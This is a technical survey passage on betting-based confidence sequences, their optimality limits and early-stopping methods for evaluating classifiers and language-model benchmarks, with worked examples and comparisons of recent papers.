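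Kuzborskij and colleagues also bound the average log-wealth, which leads to new versions of the Bernoulli-KL and empirical Bernstein bounds. This requires another divergence, from the Rényi family, and splitting δ across the sample sizes. In large samples the penalty is of order KL · √TV. The square of their first bound would suggest KL · TV, but they could not close the gap. They report no experiments. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) derives PAC-Bayes bounds from a different family of divergences. Those bounds hold for one sample size at a time, and their margin grows like ln(1/δ) instead of √(ln(1/δ)). It is still an open problem which divergence gives the best possible bound.

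## How narrow a confidence sequence can be, 2023 to 2026

An evaluator who tests one finished model on fresh data can use any of the intervals from the earlier sections. The betting intervals were often the narrowest, but comparing known methods can't show how much narrower an unknown method's intervals might be. Between 2023 and 2026, several papers proved limits on how narrow the intervals from any valid method can be. These limits depend on how easily the data can distinguish the true distribution of the losses from one with a different mean.

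### The nearest distribution with another mean

Suppose the losses come from a distribution Q on the range from 0 to 1. To rule out a candidate m, the evaluator has to rule out every distribution on that range whose mean is m. The hardest one to rule out is the one most like Q, and its divergence from Q is

KL_inf(Q, m) = the smallest KL(Q‖P) over all distributions P on [0, 1] with mean m.

Statisticians call this an information projection. When each loss is 0 or 1, the nearest distribution is the Bernoulli distribution with mean m, and KL_inf equals kl(μ, m), the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with means μ and m.

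KL_inf also measures how much a gambler can win. Let Q̂ be the distribution that gives weight 1/t to each of the t observed losses. Then the log-wealth of the best fixed bet against m is exactly

H(m) = t · KL_inf(Q̂, m).

Agrawal and Ramdas credit the identity to a 2010 paper by Junya Honda and Akimichi Takemura on slot-machine problems. Half of the proof repeats the change of measure from the PAC-Bayes theorem. Write Y(x) = 1 + β(x − m) for the gambler's multiplier. Its expectation is 1 under every P with mean m, so

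Σ Q̂(x) ln Y(x) − KL(Q̂‖P) = Σ Q̂(x) ln(Y(x)P(x)/Q̂(x)) ≤ ln Σ P(x)Y(x) = 0.

No bet can therefore earn more per loss than the divergence to any such P. The best bet β* earns exactly the divergence to one such P, the distribution with mean m that we get by dividing each observed weight Q̂(x) by 1 + β*(x − m). If β* is the largest bet allowed, the new weights may add up to less than 1, and the remaining probability goes to a loss of 0 or 1.

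Example B had 100 losses, half of them 0.2 and half 0.4, and an upper limit of 0.347. Among distributions with a mean of 0.347, the one nearest to the observed losses gives probability 0.41 to a loss of 0.2, 0.54 to a loss of 0.4 and 0.05 to a loss of 1. The hardest alternative to exclude is therefore a model that fails completely on one answer in twenty but happened not to in these 100, and only more answers can make that implausible.

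### A limit for every method

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, used KL_inf to derive a lower bound on width. Suppose a method guarantees an interval no wider than w after n losses from Q, which has mean μ. Let P be any distribution whose mean is more than w above μ. The interval can't contain both means, so the evaluator can use it to decide between the two distributions, choosing P exactly when the interval contains P's mean. Whichever distribution is the true one, the decision is wrong only if the interval misses its mean, which happens with probability at most δ.

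No test can be that reliable if Q and P are too similar. Over n independent losses their divergence is n · KL(Q‖P), and it has to be at least

(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) + (1 − 2δ) ln(1/δ),

which is 2.65 for δ = 0.05. This applies to every such P, so n · KL_inf(Q, μ + w) ≥ 2.65. The same argument works for means below μ.

For a model with a risk of 5%, no method can guarantee a width below 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 questions. The Clopper-Pearson interval in Example A is 2.8 points wide. For a model whose losses are 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability, the lower limit on width after 100 answers is 0.025, while the best-fixed-bet interval in Example B is 0.080 wide.

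These limits are probably too low, because even an ideal interval is wider. For coin flips and normal data at δ = 0.01, Shekhar and Ramdas report that an interval built from the true distribution is about 3.4 times as wide as their bound. Their formulas give a ratio of 1.7, so their plots may compare a full width with a half-width.

The width of a confidence sequence at a given sample size is random, so the lower bound for sequences uses an effective width, the smallest w that the sequence reaches after at most n losses on average. This bound is the same as before, including the 2.65, so it adds no extra width for covering every sample size.

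Shekhar and Ramdas also proved an upper bound for a gambler who spreads the money evenly over all fractions. It has the same form as the lower bound, but with (2 ln(n²/δ) + 2C)/n in place of 2.65/n, where C depends on the distribution, and with the resulting distance doubled. They say it nearly matches the lower bound, which is true of how it depends on the distribution, and they knew of no such result for the older intervals. But at 1,000 losses and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is at least seven times the lower one. The proof also assumes that all losses lie strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes right-or-wrong scoring, although Shekhar and Ramdas say the assumption only simplifies the result.

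Their comparison for large fixed samples is sharper. When the gambler sizes the bets for a known n, the total width of the betting interval is at most about

2σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

or 5.43 standard errors at δ = 0.05. Bernstein's inequality gives the same width if the evaluator knows the variance. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein interval has ln(4/δ) in place of ln(2/δ), which makes it 5.92 standard errors wide. The textbook interval is only 3.92 standard errors wide, so the theorem shows that betting is at least as good as the Bernstein family, not that it is the best possible.

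The limit also leaves out terms that matter in small samples. For the closed-form betting interval, the next term in the width is 4 ln(2/δ)/(3n). With 100 losses, a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.049, almost as large as the leading term of 0.054.

Shekhar and Ramdas extended the comparison to a finite benchmark graded without repeats. After half the items are graded, the limiting width of the betting interval is at most 72% of its value for an unlimited population. For a Bernstein bound with known variance, the figure is 71%. After 90% of the items, the same formulas give 39% for betting and 32% for the Bernstein bound, so there is still room to narrow the betting interval when evaluators grade most of a benchmark.

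### No better kind of bet

All the gamblers so far multiply their wealth by 1 + β(X − m). A more complicated payoff might make wealth grow faster when m is not the true mean. The proof of Ville's inequality would still work if the payoff were never negative and its expectation were at most 1 whenever the mean is m. Statisticians call such a payoff an e-variable.

Clerico (2024), in *On the optimality of coin-betting for mean estimation*, proved that every e-variable for the hypothesis "the mean is m" lies on or below some line 1 + β(x − m) with an allowed β, so nothing is lost by ignoring the other payoffs. If a payoff did not lie on or below any of these lines, it would exceed some line through height 1 at m at two points, one on each side of m. Under the distribution on those two points with mean m, its expected value would be more than 1, which the definition of an e-variable rules out.

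Hoeffding's bound corresponds to the payoff exp(λ(x − m) − λ²/8). With m = 0.12 and λ = −0.3, it multiplies the wealth by 1.025 for a correct answer and by 0.759 for an error. The plain bet β = −0.25 multiplies it by 1.030 and 0.780, which is better in both cases. Over the spam classifier's 1,000 emails, with 87 errors, the Hoeffding payoff multiplies the wealth by 0.26 and the plain bet multiplies it by 215.

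Any e-variable that pays more than a plain bet for some losses, however, must pay less for others. So an evaluator who wants tighter intervals of this kind only needs to search for a better β, though the theorem doesn't show how to choose it.

Clerico extended the result to payoffs that depend on a whole sequence of losses, provided the losses can take only finitely many values and the hypothesis is only that the expected next loss is always m. It fails if the evaluator also assumes that the losses are independent with the same distribution. Suppose each loss is 0, ½ or 1, and m = ½. If the first two losses are 1 and ½, a coin-bettor can at most double the starting money. But under independence that pair has a probability of at most 1/8, so a ticket that pays 8 for it and nothing otherwise would be fair. (Clerico's own example pays 4.)

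With right-or-wrong losses, the two hypotheses coincide and coin-betting stays optimal. With partial-credit losses, independence makes better tests possible, but how much better is an open question. The theorem doesn't cover intervals built in other ways, such as Clopper-Pearson at a fixed sample size.

### One mixture for hard and ordinary data

If the payoff has to be 1 + β(X − m), the gambler can only choose how to spread the money over the fractions β, and that choice determines the regret. On worst-case data, regret has to grow like ln t, because roughly √t fractions are each clearly the best on some sequence of t losses, and at least one of them must have no more than about 1/√t of the money near it.

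Ordinary data are easier, because against the true mean the best fraction shrinks towards zero. An even spread doesn't benefit from this. Agrawal and Ramdas show that on every sequence its regret is at least

½ ln V − ln(√(2π) · max(m, 1 − m)),

where V is the sum of (X_i − m)² so far. The Robbins mixture from 1970 does benefit, but in the version that Orabona and Jun used, all the bets lie between −1 and 1. Against m = 0.347 in Example B, the best bet is −1.53. A gambler limited to −1 multiplies the money by 1.086 for each pair of losses instead of 1.126, and so falls behind by 1.8 in log-wealth for every 100 losses. The regret grows in proportion to t. The limit on the bets does no such harm when m is the true mean, but in this example it makes rejecting the false value take about 40% longer.

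Agrawal and Ramdas remove the problem by stretching the Robbins mixture over the full range of allowed bets. Half the money goes to upward bets and half to downward bets. On each side, the density has the same formula as in PRECiSE-R70, with each bet measured as a share of the largest bet allowed in its direction. About 53% of the money goes to bets below 1% of the maximum, including 38% to bets below a millionth of it, and 17% goes to bets above half the maximum. The density is everywhere at least 16% of the density of an even spread, so the mixture always has at least 16% as much wealth as the even spread, and its regret is at most ln(t + 1) + 2.8 on every sequence.

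If V grows without limit while the mixture's wealth stays bounded, the regret is eventually at most about ln ln V. The wealth stays bounded with probability one when m is the true mean. No strategy can achieve a smaller multiple of ln ln V, because the best fixed bet's log-wealth repeatedly reaches about ln ln V on data with mean m.

Orabona and Jun had suggested a simpler way to get both guarantees, which is to split the initial money evenly between the universal portfolio and the Robbins mixture. The resulting regret is at most ln 2 more than the smaller of the two regrets. Agrawal and Ramdas prove that a split of this kind also keeps the faster of the two long-run growth rates, for both bounded and unbounded data.

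Their explicit finite-sample bound has large constants, which they did not try to optimise. One of its terms, 2/min(m, 1 − m)², is 200 for m = 0.10. The ordinary logarithmic bound is smaller at any feasible sample size.

### Rejecting a false value quickly

A company trying to show that its classifier's risk is below 0.10 cares about how soon the wealth of the gambler betting against 0.10 reaches 20. Every valid test needs at least ln(1/δ)/KL_inf(Q, m) observed losses on average. If the risk is 0.087, this minimum is about 3,100 emails, the same number that Kelly's gambler needed when he knew the risk in advance.

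Orabona (2026), in *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs*, worked out what not knowing the risk adds. The paper dates from October 2026. As δ goes to zero, the expected number of losses approaches

(ln(1/δ) + a · ln ln(1/|β*|)) / KL_inf(Q, m),

where β* is Kelly's fraction. (The second term disappears if |β*| is above 1/e.) The number a describes how thinly the gambler spreads money over very small bets. If one measures bets by ln(1/|β|), the density of the money falls off like that quantity to the power −a. The total has to be finite, so a can't be less than 1.

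Robbins-type mixtures have a = 1. These include the mixture by Agrawal and Ramdas and the even split between the universal portfolio and the older Robbins mixture. The mixture in Orabona's 2018 report has a = 2, so it can take twice as long to rule out a false value that is very close to the truth. The universal portfolio alone has infinite a, so its expected time can be any multiple of the optimum.

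No valid test can avoid the extra term in general. To prove this, Orabona considers R possible alternatives whose best bets differ from one another by factors of 4. By the time a reliable test rejects, the data also identify the true alternative, which takes an additional ln R of information. This holds even if the evaluator knows the R alternatives in advance.

What counts as optimal depends on the criterion, however. In *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm*, Balsubramani (2026) studies a related game with exponential payoffs, in which an opponent chooses when the data cross the boundary. The optimal mixture in this game has a density proportional to 1/(|β| ln²(1/|β|)), the same shape near zero that gives a = 2 under Orabona's criterion.

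Orabona's analysis also gives the effective width of the confidence sequence. With a = 1 and very small δ, it is about

√(8σ²(ln(1/δ) + ln ln n)/n).

The upper bound of Shekhar and Ramdas had 2 ln n where this one has ln ln n. If δ is small enough that ln(1/δ) dominates, the leading term is the same as in the textbook interval for a fixed sample size.

These results are for the mixture's exact wealth. Orabona shows that a test using Agrawal and Ramdas's published regret bound can take twice as long as one using their mixture itself. The paper includes a program that makes the exact calculation practical. It uses the fast Fourier transform, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of losses.

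### At 300 emails

At the usual error level of δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is only 3, and the asymptotic formulas omit constants of about that size. For the classifier with a risk of 0.087, Orabona's formula with a = 1 predicts that the company can reject 0.10 after about 3,700 emails. At a steady 8.7% error rate, the mixture by Agrawal and Ramdas needs about 6,600, the even split about 7,000 and the universal portfolio about 7,900. The crude ten-pot gambler needed only 5,400 because two of its ten fractions happened to be close to the best one.

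The differences are even smaller after a few hundred emails. The table gives the intervals computed from exact wealth for a classifier with 30 errors in 300 emails. The last column shows how far the upper limit would be above an observed error rate of 10% after a million emails.

| How the gambler splits the money | 300 emails | A million emails |
|---|---|---|
| Universal portfolio | 5.0% to 17.1% | 0.136 points |
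| Half universal portfolio, half Robbins | 5.1% to 17.0% | 0.120 points |
| Robbins over the full range | 4.9% to 17.0% | 0.115 points |

The universal portfolio is infinitely worse than the other two by Orabona's criterion, but at 300 emails it gives almost the same interval. At a million emails, its margin is 18% wider than that of the full-range Robbins mixture. Requiring the guarantee to hold at every sample size affects the 300-email interval much more than the choice of mixture does. Clopper-Pearson, which is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, gives 6.8% to 14.0% for the same data.

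An evaluator with a few hundred graded answers therefore can't use asymptotic optimality to choose a mixture. Orabona leaves open how to choose among mixtures with a = 1, and how to divide the money in a split. An evaluator can make these choices for a particular test by computing the intervals for plausible error counts before grading begins.

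## Deciding when to stop collecting evaluation data, 2020 to 2026

A company using a confidence sequence can stop grading at any time and for any reason, because the guarantee holds at whatever sample size it stops at. How much data this saves depends on the company's goal. It can stop once the interval is narrow enough if it wants an estimate of a certain precision, or once the whole interval lies on one side of a pass mark if it wants a verdict.

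### Precision and pass marks

The sample sizes below are for right-or-wrong losses at δ = 0.05, with the universal portfolio's regret bound. They ignore chance fluctuation, so a model with a risk of 5% gets one question in twenty wrong throughout. The company keeps every candidate m with

t · kl(μ̂, m) < 3.00 + R(t), where R(t) is about ½ ln(πt).

The confidence sequence needs about 7,600 questions to estimate a 5% error rate to within one percentage point. The fixed-sample Bernoulli-KL interval needs about 3,500 and Clopper-Pearson about 1,900, but the company would have to guess the error rate to choose those numbers in advance. A wrong guess could make the chosen number far too small or too large, because the number needed depends heavily on the error rate. At an error rate of 50%, the confidence sequence needs about 45,000 questions for the same precision.

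Partial credit can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. The 1,000 losses alternating between 0.2 and 0.4 were enough for a margin of one percentage point, while right-or-wrong losses with the same mean of 0.3 would require about 37,000 examples.

With a pass mark, the sample size depends mostly on how far the model is from the mark. This table shows how many questions the company needs to establish that the risk is below 10%:

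| Observed error rate | Full confidence sequence | Bets against the pass mark only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53 | 36 |
| 2% | 120 | 75 |
| 5% | 390 | 270 |
| 7% | 1,300 | 910 |
| 8% | 3,200 | 2,300 |
| 9% | 14,600 | 11,000 |
| 9.5% | 65,000 | 50,000 |

The last column is for a company that cares only about the pass mark and says so in advance. This test needs a single gambler, who bets that the losses will average less than 0.10. If the risk is 0.10 or more, these bets are fair or unfavorable, so the gambler's wealth reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. The universal portfolio puts only about a fifth of its money on such bets, so moving all the money there multiplies the wealth by almost five. The column also uses exact wealth instead of the regret bound. The test gives the company a verdict but no interval.

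Actual stopping times vary widely around these figures. For a model with a risk of 5%, each error halves the wealth of the best fixed bet against 10%, and recovering the loss takes about 13 correct answers. The stopping time of about 390 has a standard deviation of roughly 200. If the risk is exactly 10%, the test should never pass the model, and with probability at least 95% it never does. The company therefore needs to set a limit at which it gives up, and the guarantee still holds if it stops there.

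### Claims that an early stop does not support

The guarantee covers the interval, not the observed error rate when the test stops. Suppose a model has a risk of 5% and the company stops when the upper limit drops below 10%. With probability 6.6%, the first 53 answers are all correct and the test ends there. The claim "below 10%" is then true, but the observed error rate is zero. If many teams followed this rule, the average of their observed error rates would be below 5%, because the lucky teams stop early and count as much as the others. Their total errors divided by their total questions would still be 5%, by Abraham Wald's identity. A single team can't use that fact, so it should report the interval and the stopping rule along with the observed rate.

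The order of the questions matters more when a test may end early. On a benchmark sorted from easy to hard, a model that fails 2% of the easy questions passes after about 120 of them, regardless of how it would have done on the harder ones. Shuffling the questions before the test fixes this, but Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, leaves shuffling off by default, as Pilditch (2026) points out in *Knowing When to Stop*.

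Clustered questions are a more serious problem. Suppose questions come in groups of ten about the same document, the model gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, and its risk is exactly 10%. The first six groups are all correct with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. When that happens, a company that treats the answers as separate draws announces a risk below 10% after 53 correct answers in a row, during the sixth group. It therefore makes a false claim more than half the time, although the allowed error level is 5%. The bets are unfair because the first answer in a group shows whether the other nine are correct. If the groups are the same size, the company can fix the test by treating each group's average loss as one observation.

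If a provider updates a model partway through its test, or users start asking different questions, the intervals may be narrow and still describe neither the risk before the change nor the risk after it.

A company that tests several models must share δ among them if it wants all its claims to be right together. With ten models, giving each a tenth of δ raises the 390 questions to about 540. For 395 models the figure is 770, only twice the original. (These figures don't cover models that the company built with the help of the test answers.)

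Sharing is harder if new models keep arriving. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, consider a controller that a company repeatedly replaces with versions trained in simulation. A new version may take over only if a betting-based upper bound on its expected cost is below a fixed threshold. The test reweights data from the version already in service to estimate how the candidate would have performed, so testing never requires running an unsafe candidate.

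The simplest schedule would give successive tests 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the total error level, which soon leaves very little for later tests. When a test approves a candidate, Tangri and Calliess therefore give its share to the next test. They can do this because a correct approval doesn't use up the share, and after a wrong one the series already contains the one failure that the total error level allows for. After a refusal, the next candidate can be tested on the same data, provided nobody used them to train or choose it. The reweighting is the weak point, because the method needs a known upper limit on the weights. The program clips any weight above that limit, which would make a candidate look safer than it is.

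### When the intervals contradict each other

If every assumption holds, there is at least a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the model's true risk. An evaluator can track the running intersection, which is the set of values contained in every interval so far. If it becomes empty, no constant risk is compatible with all the intervals. Either an assumption is wrong or at least one interval missed the true risk by chance, which has a probability of at most 5%.

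Suppose a model errs on 2% of the first 1,000 questions, and then an update raises its error rate to 10%. At the thousandth question the upper limit is 4.1%. After about 980 more questions the lower limit rises above 4.1%, so the intersection of all the intervals so far is empty. The company should then look for the cause. A program that reports only the latest interval would show nothing unusual, because that interval looks normal on its own.

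A non-empty intersection proves little, however. If the update had raised the error rate from 2% to 4%, the intervals would have kept overlapping around 4%, and the check would probably never have detected the change. It also can't detect a biased sample if the bias stays constant.

Khosravi and Huo include a similar check in their method for ranking models. The method keeps a list of the orderings that the data haven't ruled out. If none are left, or if the method has declared each of two models better than the other, they tell the evaluator to report an error.

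### The benchmark average and the population risk

Many evaluators grade a finite benchmark in random order without repeating items. The natural quantity to estimate is then the average loss over the benchmark, which they would know exactly after grading every item. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas extended betting-based confidence sequences to this kind of sampling without replacement.

Let N be the number of items and m a candidate for the benchmark average. If m is correct, the expected next loss is the average of the losses still to come,

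m_t = (Nm − (X₁ + … + X_{t−1})) / (N − t + 1).

The gambler bets against m_t, which changes from round to round, and each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + β_t(X_t − m_t). The game is fair if m is the benchmark average, and the rest of the construction stays the same.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the candidate average is m = 0.10. If the first 500 questions produce only 25 failures, the expected next loss under that candidate rises to 0.15. A gambler who expects the model to keep failing 5% of the time now has much better odds. The results also rule out some candidates without any betting, because the benchmark average can no longer be below 2.5% or above 52.5%.

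The saving depends on how much of the benchmark the company has to grade. With the universal portfolio's forecasts and exact wealth, a model that fails 5% of the questions passes the 10% mark after about 280 of the 1,000. If the company drew the questions with replacement, it would need about 370. A model that fails 9% passes only after about 950, which is far fewer than 14,600 but saves the company from grading only about 50 questions.

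These two sample sizes apply to different questions. After grading all 1,000 questions and finding 90 failures, the company knows that the benchmark average is 9.0%. If the benchmark is a random sample from a larger population, the interval for the population risk is 6.0% to 12.8%. The company can say that the model scored better than the pass mark on this benchmark, but not that it would do so on questions of this kind in general. If someone chose the questions by hand, the data don't support any interval for the population risk.

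A language model may answer the same question differently when asked again. The quantity being estimated may then be the expected benchmark score over repeated runs, which a company still doesn't know after running every question once.

### Stopping early on language-model benchmarks

Repeated testing at full length is expensive, and by August 2026 many papers had studied how to avoid it. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers. Many of the methods pick a small set of informative questions and predict the results on the rest, often from the results of older models. Sequential stopping is a smaller branch, and Ling and colleagues warn that its savings depend on difficulty, that closely matched models may need nearly the whole benchmark, and that testing in stages can take longer even when it costs less.

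Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, measured how early testing could stop, using stored results for 206 models that answer questions about images. They used Pocock's group-sequential method rather than betting, and checked the results after each additional 100 questions. On average across the models, a 95% interval of ±2.5 points required 20% of the roughly 14,400 questions. An interval of ±2 points required about 30%, and ±1.5 points about half.

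The evaluators also compared 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models, stopping when a difference became significant. If the models were more than two points apart, the test usually saved at least 60% of the questions. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically used the full set. Allowing the test to also stop once it established that the models were within two points of each other saved many of those questions. When the evaluators dropped every model that was clearly below 60 points and measured the others to ±2 points, they used 30% of the full budget.

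These figures are for one model or one pair at a time. Arviv and colleagues didn't correct for the number of pairs, so a ranking built from their comparisons may contain a false statement more than 5% of the time. Their method also relies on a normal approximation and requires the number of looks to be fixed in advance. Some of the saving comes from the benchmark's scoring, which gives equal weight to datasets of very different sizes. The smallest and noisiest datasets limit the precision, so using all the questions instead of 55% of them narrowed the interval only from 2.9 points to 2.7.

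Khosravi and Huo use betting and do correct for multiple comparisons. For each ordered pair of models, a gambler bets that the first will outscore the second on the next question, splitting the money across five fixed betting fractions. Because both models answer the same questions, the gambler bets on the difference between their scores. The offset for a finite benchmark works like the moving target above.

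To control all the comparisons at once, they test whole orderings of the models. If an ordering is true, some of the gamblers are playing fair or unfavourable games, and the average wealth of those gamblers has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however their results depend on one another. When the average reaches 20, the method discards the ordering. The exact version is impractical for long lists, so they also give a shortcut, which certifies at least every pair whose gambler's wealth reaches 20 times the number of ordered pairs. For 395 models that is about 3.1 million units, but wealth grows exponentially, and its natural logarithm needs to reach only 15 instead of 3.

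They replayed the stored results of 395 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard in random order. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, settling which models belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation. Most of the models were nowhere near the top three, and the method stopped testing each one as soon as its own status was clear. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, the same question took 31%. (In absolute terms, testing all 395 still cost four times as much.)

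The full ranking needed more data. Halfway through MMLU, the method had certified 86% of the true differences among the 395 models, but on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, it had certified only 26%. On the science test ARC-Challenge, it had certified none of the differences among the top twenty models. One of 900 replays contained a wrong statement, which is consistent with the guarantee and suggests that the method is more conservative than necessary. The stored results date from January 2024, and the method would save less data on a leaderboard with more closely matched models.

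In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models on complete benchmarks up to twenty times. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, nine of the twenty single-run rankings differed from the ranking based on all twenty runs.

Suppose two models are run repeatedly on a fixed benchmark and are equally good overall, but one is better at geometry and the other at algebra. A gambler who bets more on the geometry questions will get rich, although neither model is better on average. Gao and colleagues prove that, for bets like theirs, the stake on each group of questions has to be proportional to that group's share of the benchmark. Questions whose results may depend on one another, such as the turns of one conversation, go in the same group. In simulations, a method that treated every question as an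 independent draw from one population made false claims too often when the questions were grouped or favoured different models.

The method uses an empirical Bernstein process, which is related to a plain bet but slightly less efficient. On GSM8K it ranked 41 of the 45 pairs after two complete runs. The fastest competitor with the same guarantee needed six runs, hence the reported saving of 67%. This saving is in repeated runs, and each run still includes every question. The method also requires the runs to be independent, which nobody can check from the scores. For example, two runs with different random seeds may share a cache of stored answers.

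### Choosing which question to ask next

An evaluator might need even less data by choosing which questions to ask as well as when to stop. Hsu and Shekhar tried this for a single model on a fixed set of questions. They used older models' records to predict how likely the new model was to answer each question correctly, then asked the questions that should narrow the interval fastest.

Two kinds of confidence sequence can be built when some questions are asked less often than others. The betting version gives more weight to answers to rarely asked questions, to compensate for their rarity. This widens the range of possible outcomes, so a gambler who can't borrow must make smaller bets. If the sampling rule picks some question a tenth as often as uniform sampling would, the largest possible bet that accuracy is above 90% drops from 0.53 to 0.09. The other version uses likelihood ratios, which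 compare the predicted chance of each answer with its chance under the most similar set of predictions that average to m, the accuracy being tested. When the true chances are known, no other fair payoff grows faster on average, but wrong predictions hurt this version more than the betting version.

In experiments on simulated data, no rule for choosing questions was always best, and picking questions uniformly at random was often competitive. With 500 questions and known probabilities, the betting version did much worse with the complicated rule than with random choice. The results are preliminary and include no tests on real benchmarks. For now, they give evaluators little reason to prefer a complicated rule to a random order.

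### Removing luck from poker results

Reducing variance also lets a test stop sooner. In poker, most of the variation in winnings comes from the cards. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) combines confidence sequences with an existing correction for this luck. Whenever the game deals a card or the tested player makes a random choice with known probabilities, the correction subtracts the estimated value of the outcome and adds the average estimated value of the possible outcomes. The correction has an expected value of zero, so the player's expected winnings stay the same even if the estimates are poor. The estimates can be improved during the test, as long as those used to correct a hand are not based on data from that hand.

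Li and colleagues applied this to 71,439 stored hands played by 15 configurations of language-model agents. The correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Estimating the expected winnings to within one big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands without the correction as with it.

That figure comes from an asymptotic confidence sequence, which relies on a normal approximation. With an exact empirical Bernstein sequence, the median ratio was only 1.37. The exact sequence has to allow for rare hands in which a player wins or loses the whole stack of 200 big blinds. In the version they used, the half-width can never be less than

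4B ln(2/δ)/t,

where B is the largest possible win or loss. With B = 200 and δ = 0.05, a margin of one big blind takes at least 2,950 hands, even if the results never vary. The factor of 4 comes from a cap on the bets and a convenient formula. A gambler who may use the full range of bets, with half the money on each side, could get the minimum down to about 740 hands.

The asymptotic sequence has no such minimum, but its guarantee is weaker. When Li and colleagues resampled the hands, the sequence excluded the true mean in 12.4% of the corrected streams, despite a nominal error level of 5%. For a margin of half a big blind, the typical corrected test stopped after only 57 hands, and a normal approximation is least reliable in small samples. The factor of 74 is therefore a good indication of how much data variance reduction can save, but not of how much it saves at a true error level of 5%.

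The exact sequence was also not fully justified for the corrected hands, because a correction can push a result beyond 200 big blinds. Li and colleagues could prove a limit only for Leduc, a much smaller poker game. In Leduc, the correction reduced the variance by a factor of eight but raised the largest possible result from 13 chips to 117. The minimum half-width rises in the same proportion as the largest possible result. An evaluator who wants an exact guarantee needs a correction that reduces the range as well as the variance.

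They also suggest that a team that stops early should publish the results up to the stop, the stopping rule, the error level, the bound on the results and the settings of the sequence, so that anyone can recompute the interval. In their simulated leaderboard, stopping at the first favourable ordinary interval produced a false claim in 61% of tests between equal players. Recomputing a confidence sequence at the same stopping times overturned nearly all of those claims.

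### Bayesian stopping

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior distribution for the risk and updates it after each answer. The posterior depends on the answers but not on the reason for stopping, so the evaluator doesn't adjust for repeated looks at the data. If the risks of different models follow the prior, 95% credible intervals contain the true risk in 95% of evaluations under any stopping rule. This rate is an average over models and may be lower for a model with one particular risk, whereas a 95% confidence sequence guarantees at least 95% coverage for every possible risk.

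The coin-betting confidence sequence and the Bayesian credible interval share much of their arithmetic. For right-or-wrong losses and a Dirichlet(1/2, 1/2) prior, the universal portfolio's exact wealth against a candidate risk m equals the prior density at m divided by the posterior density at m. The 95% confidence sequence therefore excludes m once its posterior density falls to a twentieth of its prior density. A 95% credible interval keeps the values with the highest posterior density that together hold 95% of the posterior probability, so it is usually narrower.

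Pilditch, at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote a Bayesian stopping program called optstop. It models the whole evaluation, grouping repeated answers by question and questions by task, and stops when the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. Unlike the confidence sequences above, it also stops less readily when the success rate is below 1%, because a dangerous ability may show up only occasionally.

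In nine test settings, mostly with 200 questions asked ten times each, optstop would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the full-run score by an average of 0.006. Part of the saving comes from the large number of trials planned. With continuous scores, the program stopped after 54 to 142 trials, before it had asked every question once. The comparison also measures agreement with the full run, not with the model's true ability. In a separate simulation of right-or-wrong scores, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch acknowledges this and says the stopping rule guarantees the interval's width, not its coverage. That may be enough for a team managing its computing budget, but a safety claim with a stated error level also needs guaranteed coverage.

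### Planning for a maximum sample size

A confidence sequence remains valid even if someone checks the results after a million questions, so its intervals are wider than necessary if the company will never grade more than 4,000. Group-sequential designs such as Pocock's avoid this extra width by fixing the number of looks in advance. With ten equally spaced looks, Pocock's intervals extend 2.56 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

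Mathis and Waudby-Smith developed a continuous version, which they call a confidence horizon. The evaluator chooses a first and a last sample size and may look at any time in between. If the last is ten times the first, the intervals in a horizon modelled on Pocock's design extend about 2.84 standard errors on each side throughout. Another version, modelled on the design that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, has very wide intervals at first, but they extend only 2.24 standard errors on each side at the last sample size.

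For the task of measuring a 5% error rate to within one point, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | When the company may look | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | once | 1,900 |
| Horizon, O'Brien-Fleming type | any time from 240 to 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Pocock's design | ten times | 3,100 |
| Horizon, Pocock type | any time from 400 to 4,000 | 3,800 |
| Universal portfolio, regret bound | any time | 7,600 |

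The three methods in the middle rely on a normal approximation, so their error level is close to 5% only if enough data is collected before the first look. When that is acceptable and the budget is firm, they need at most half as many questions as the universal portfolio.

The O'Brien-Fleming horizon requires the least grading of the three options, but the company has to set the maximum of 2,400 questions before it knows the error rate. If the rate is 10%, the margin at the last look is still 1.4 points, and the guarantee doesn't cover any further questions. With the universal portfolio, the company can keep grading until the margin falls to one point.
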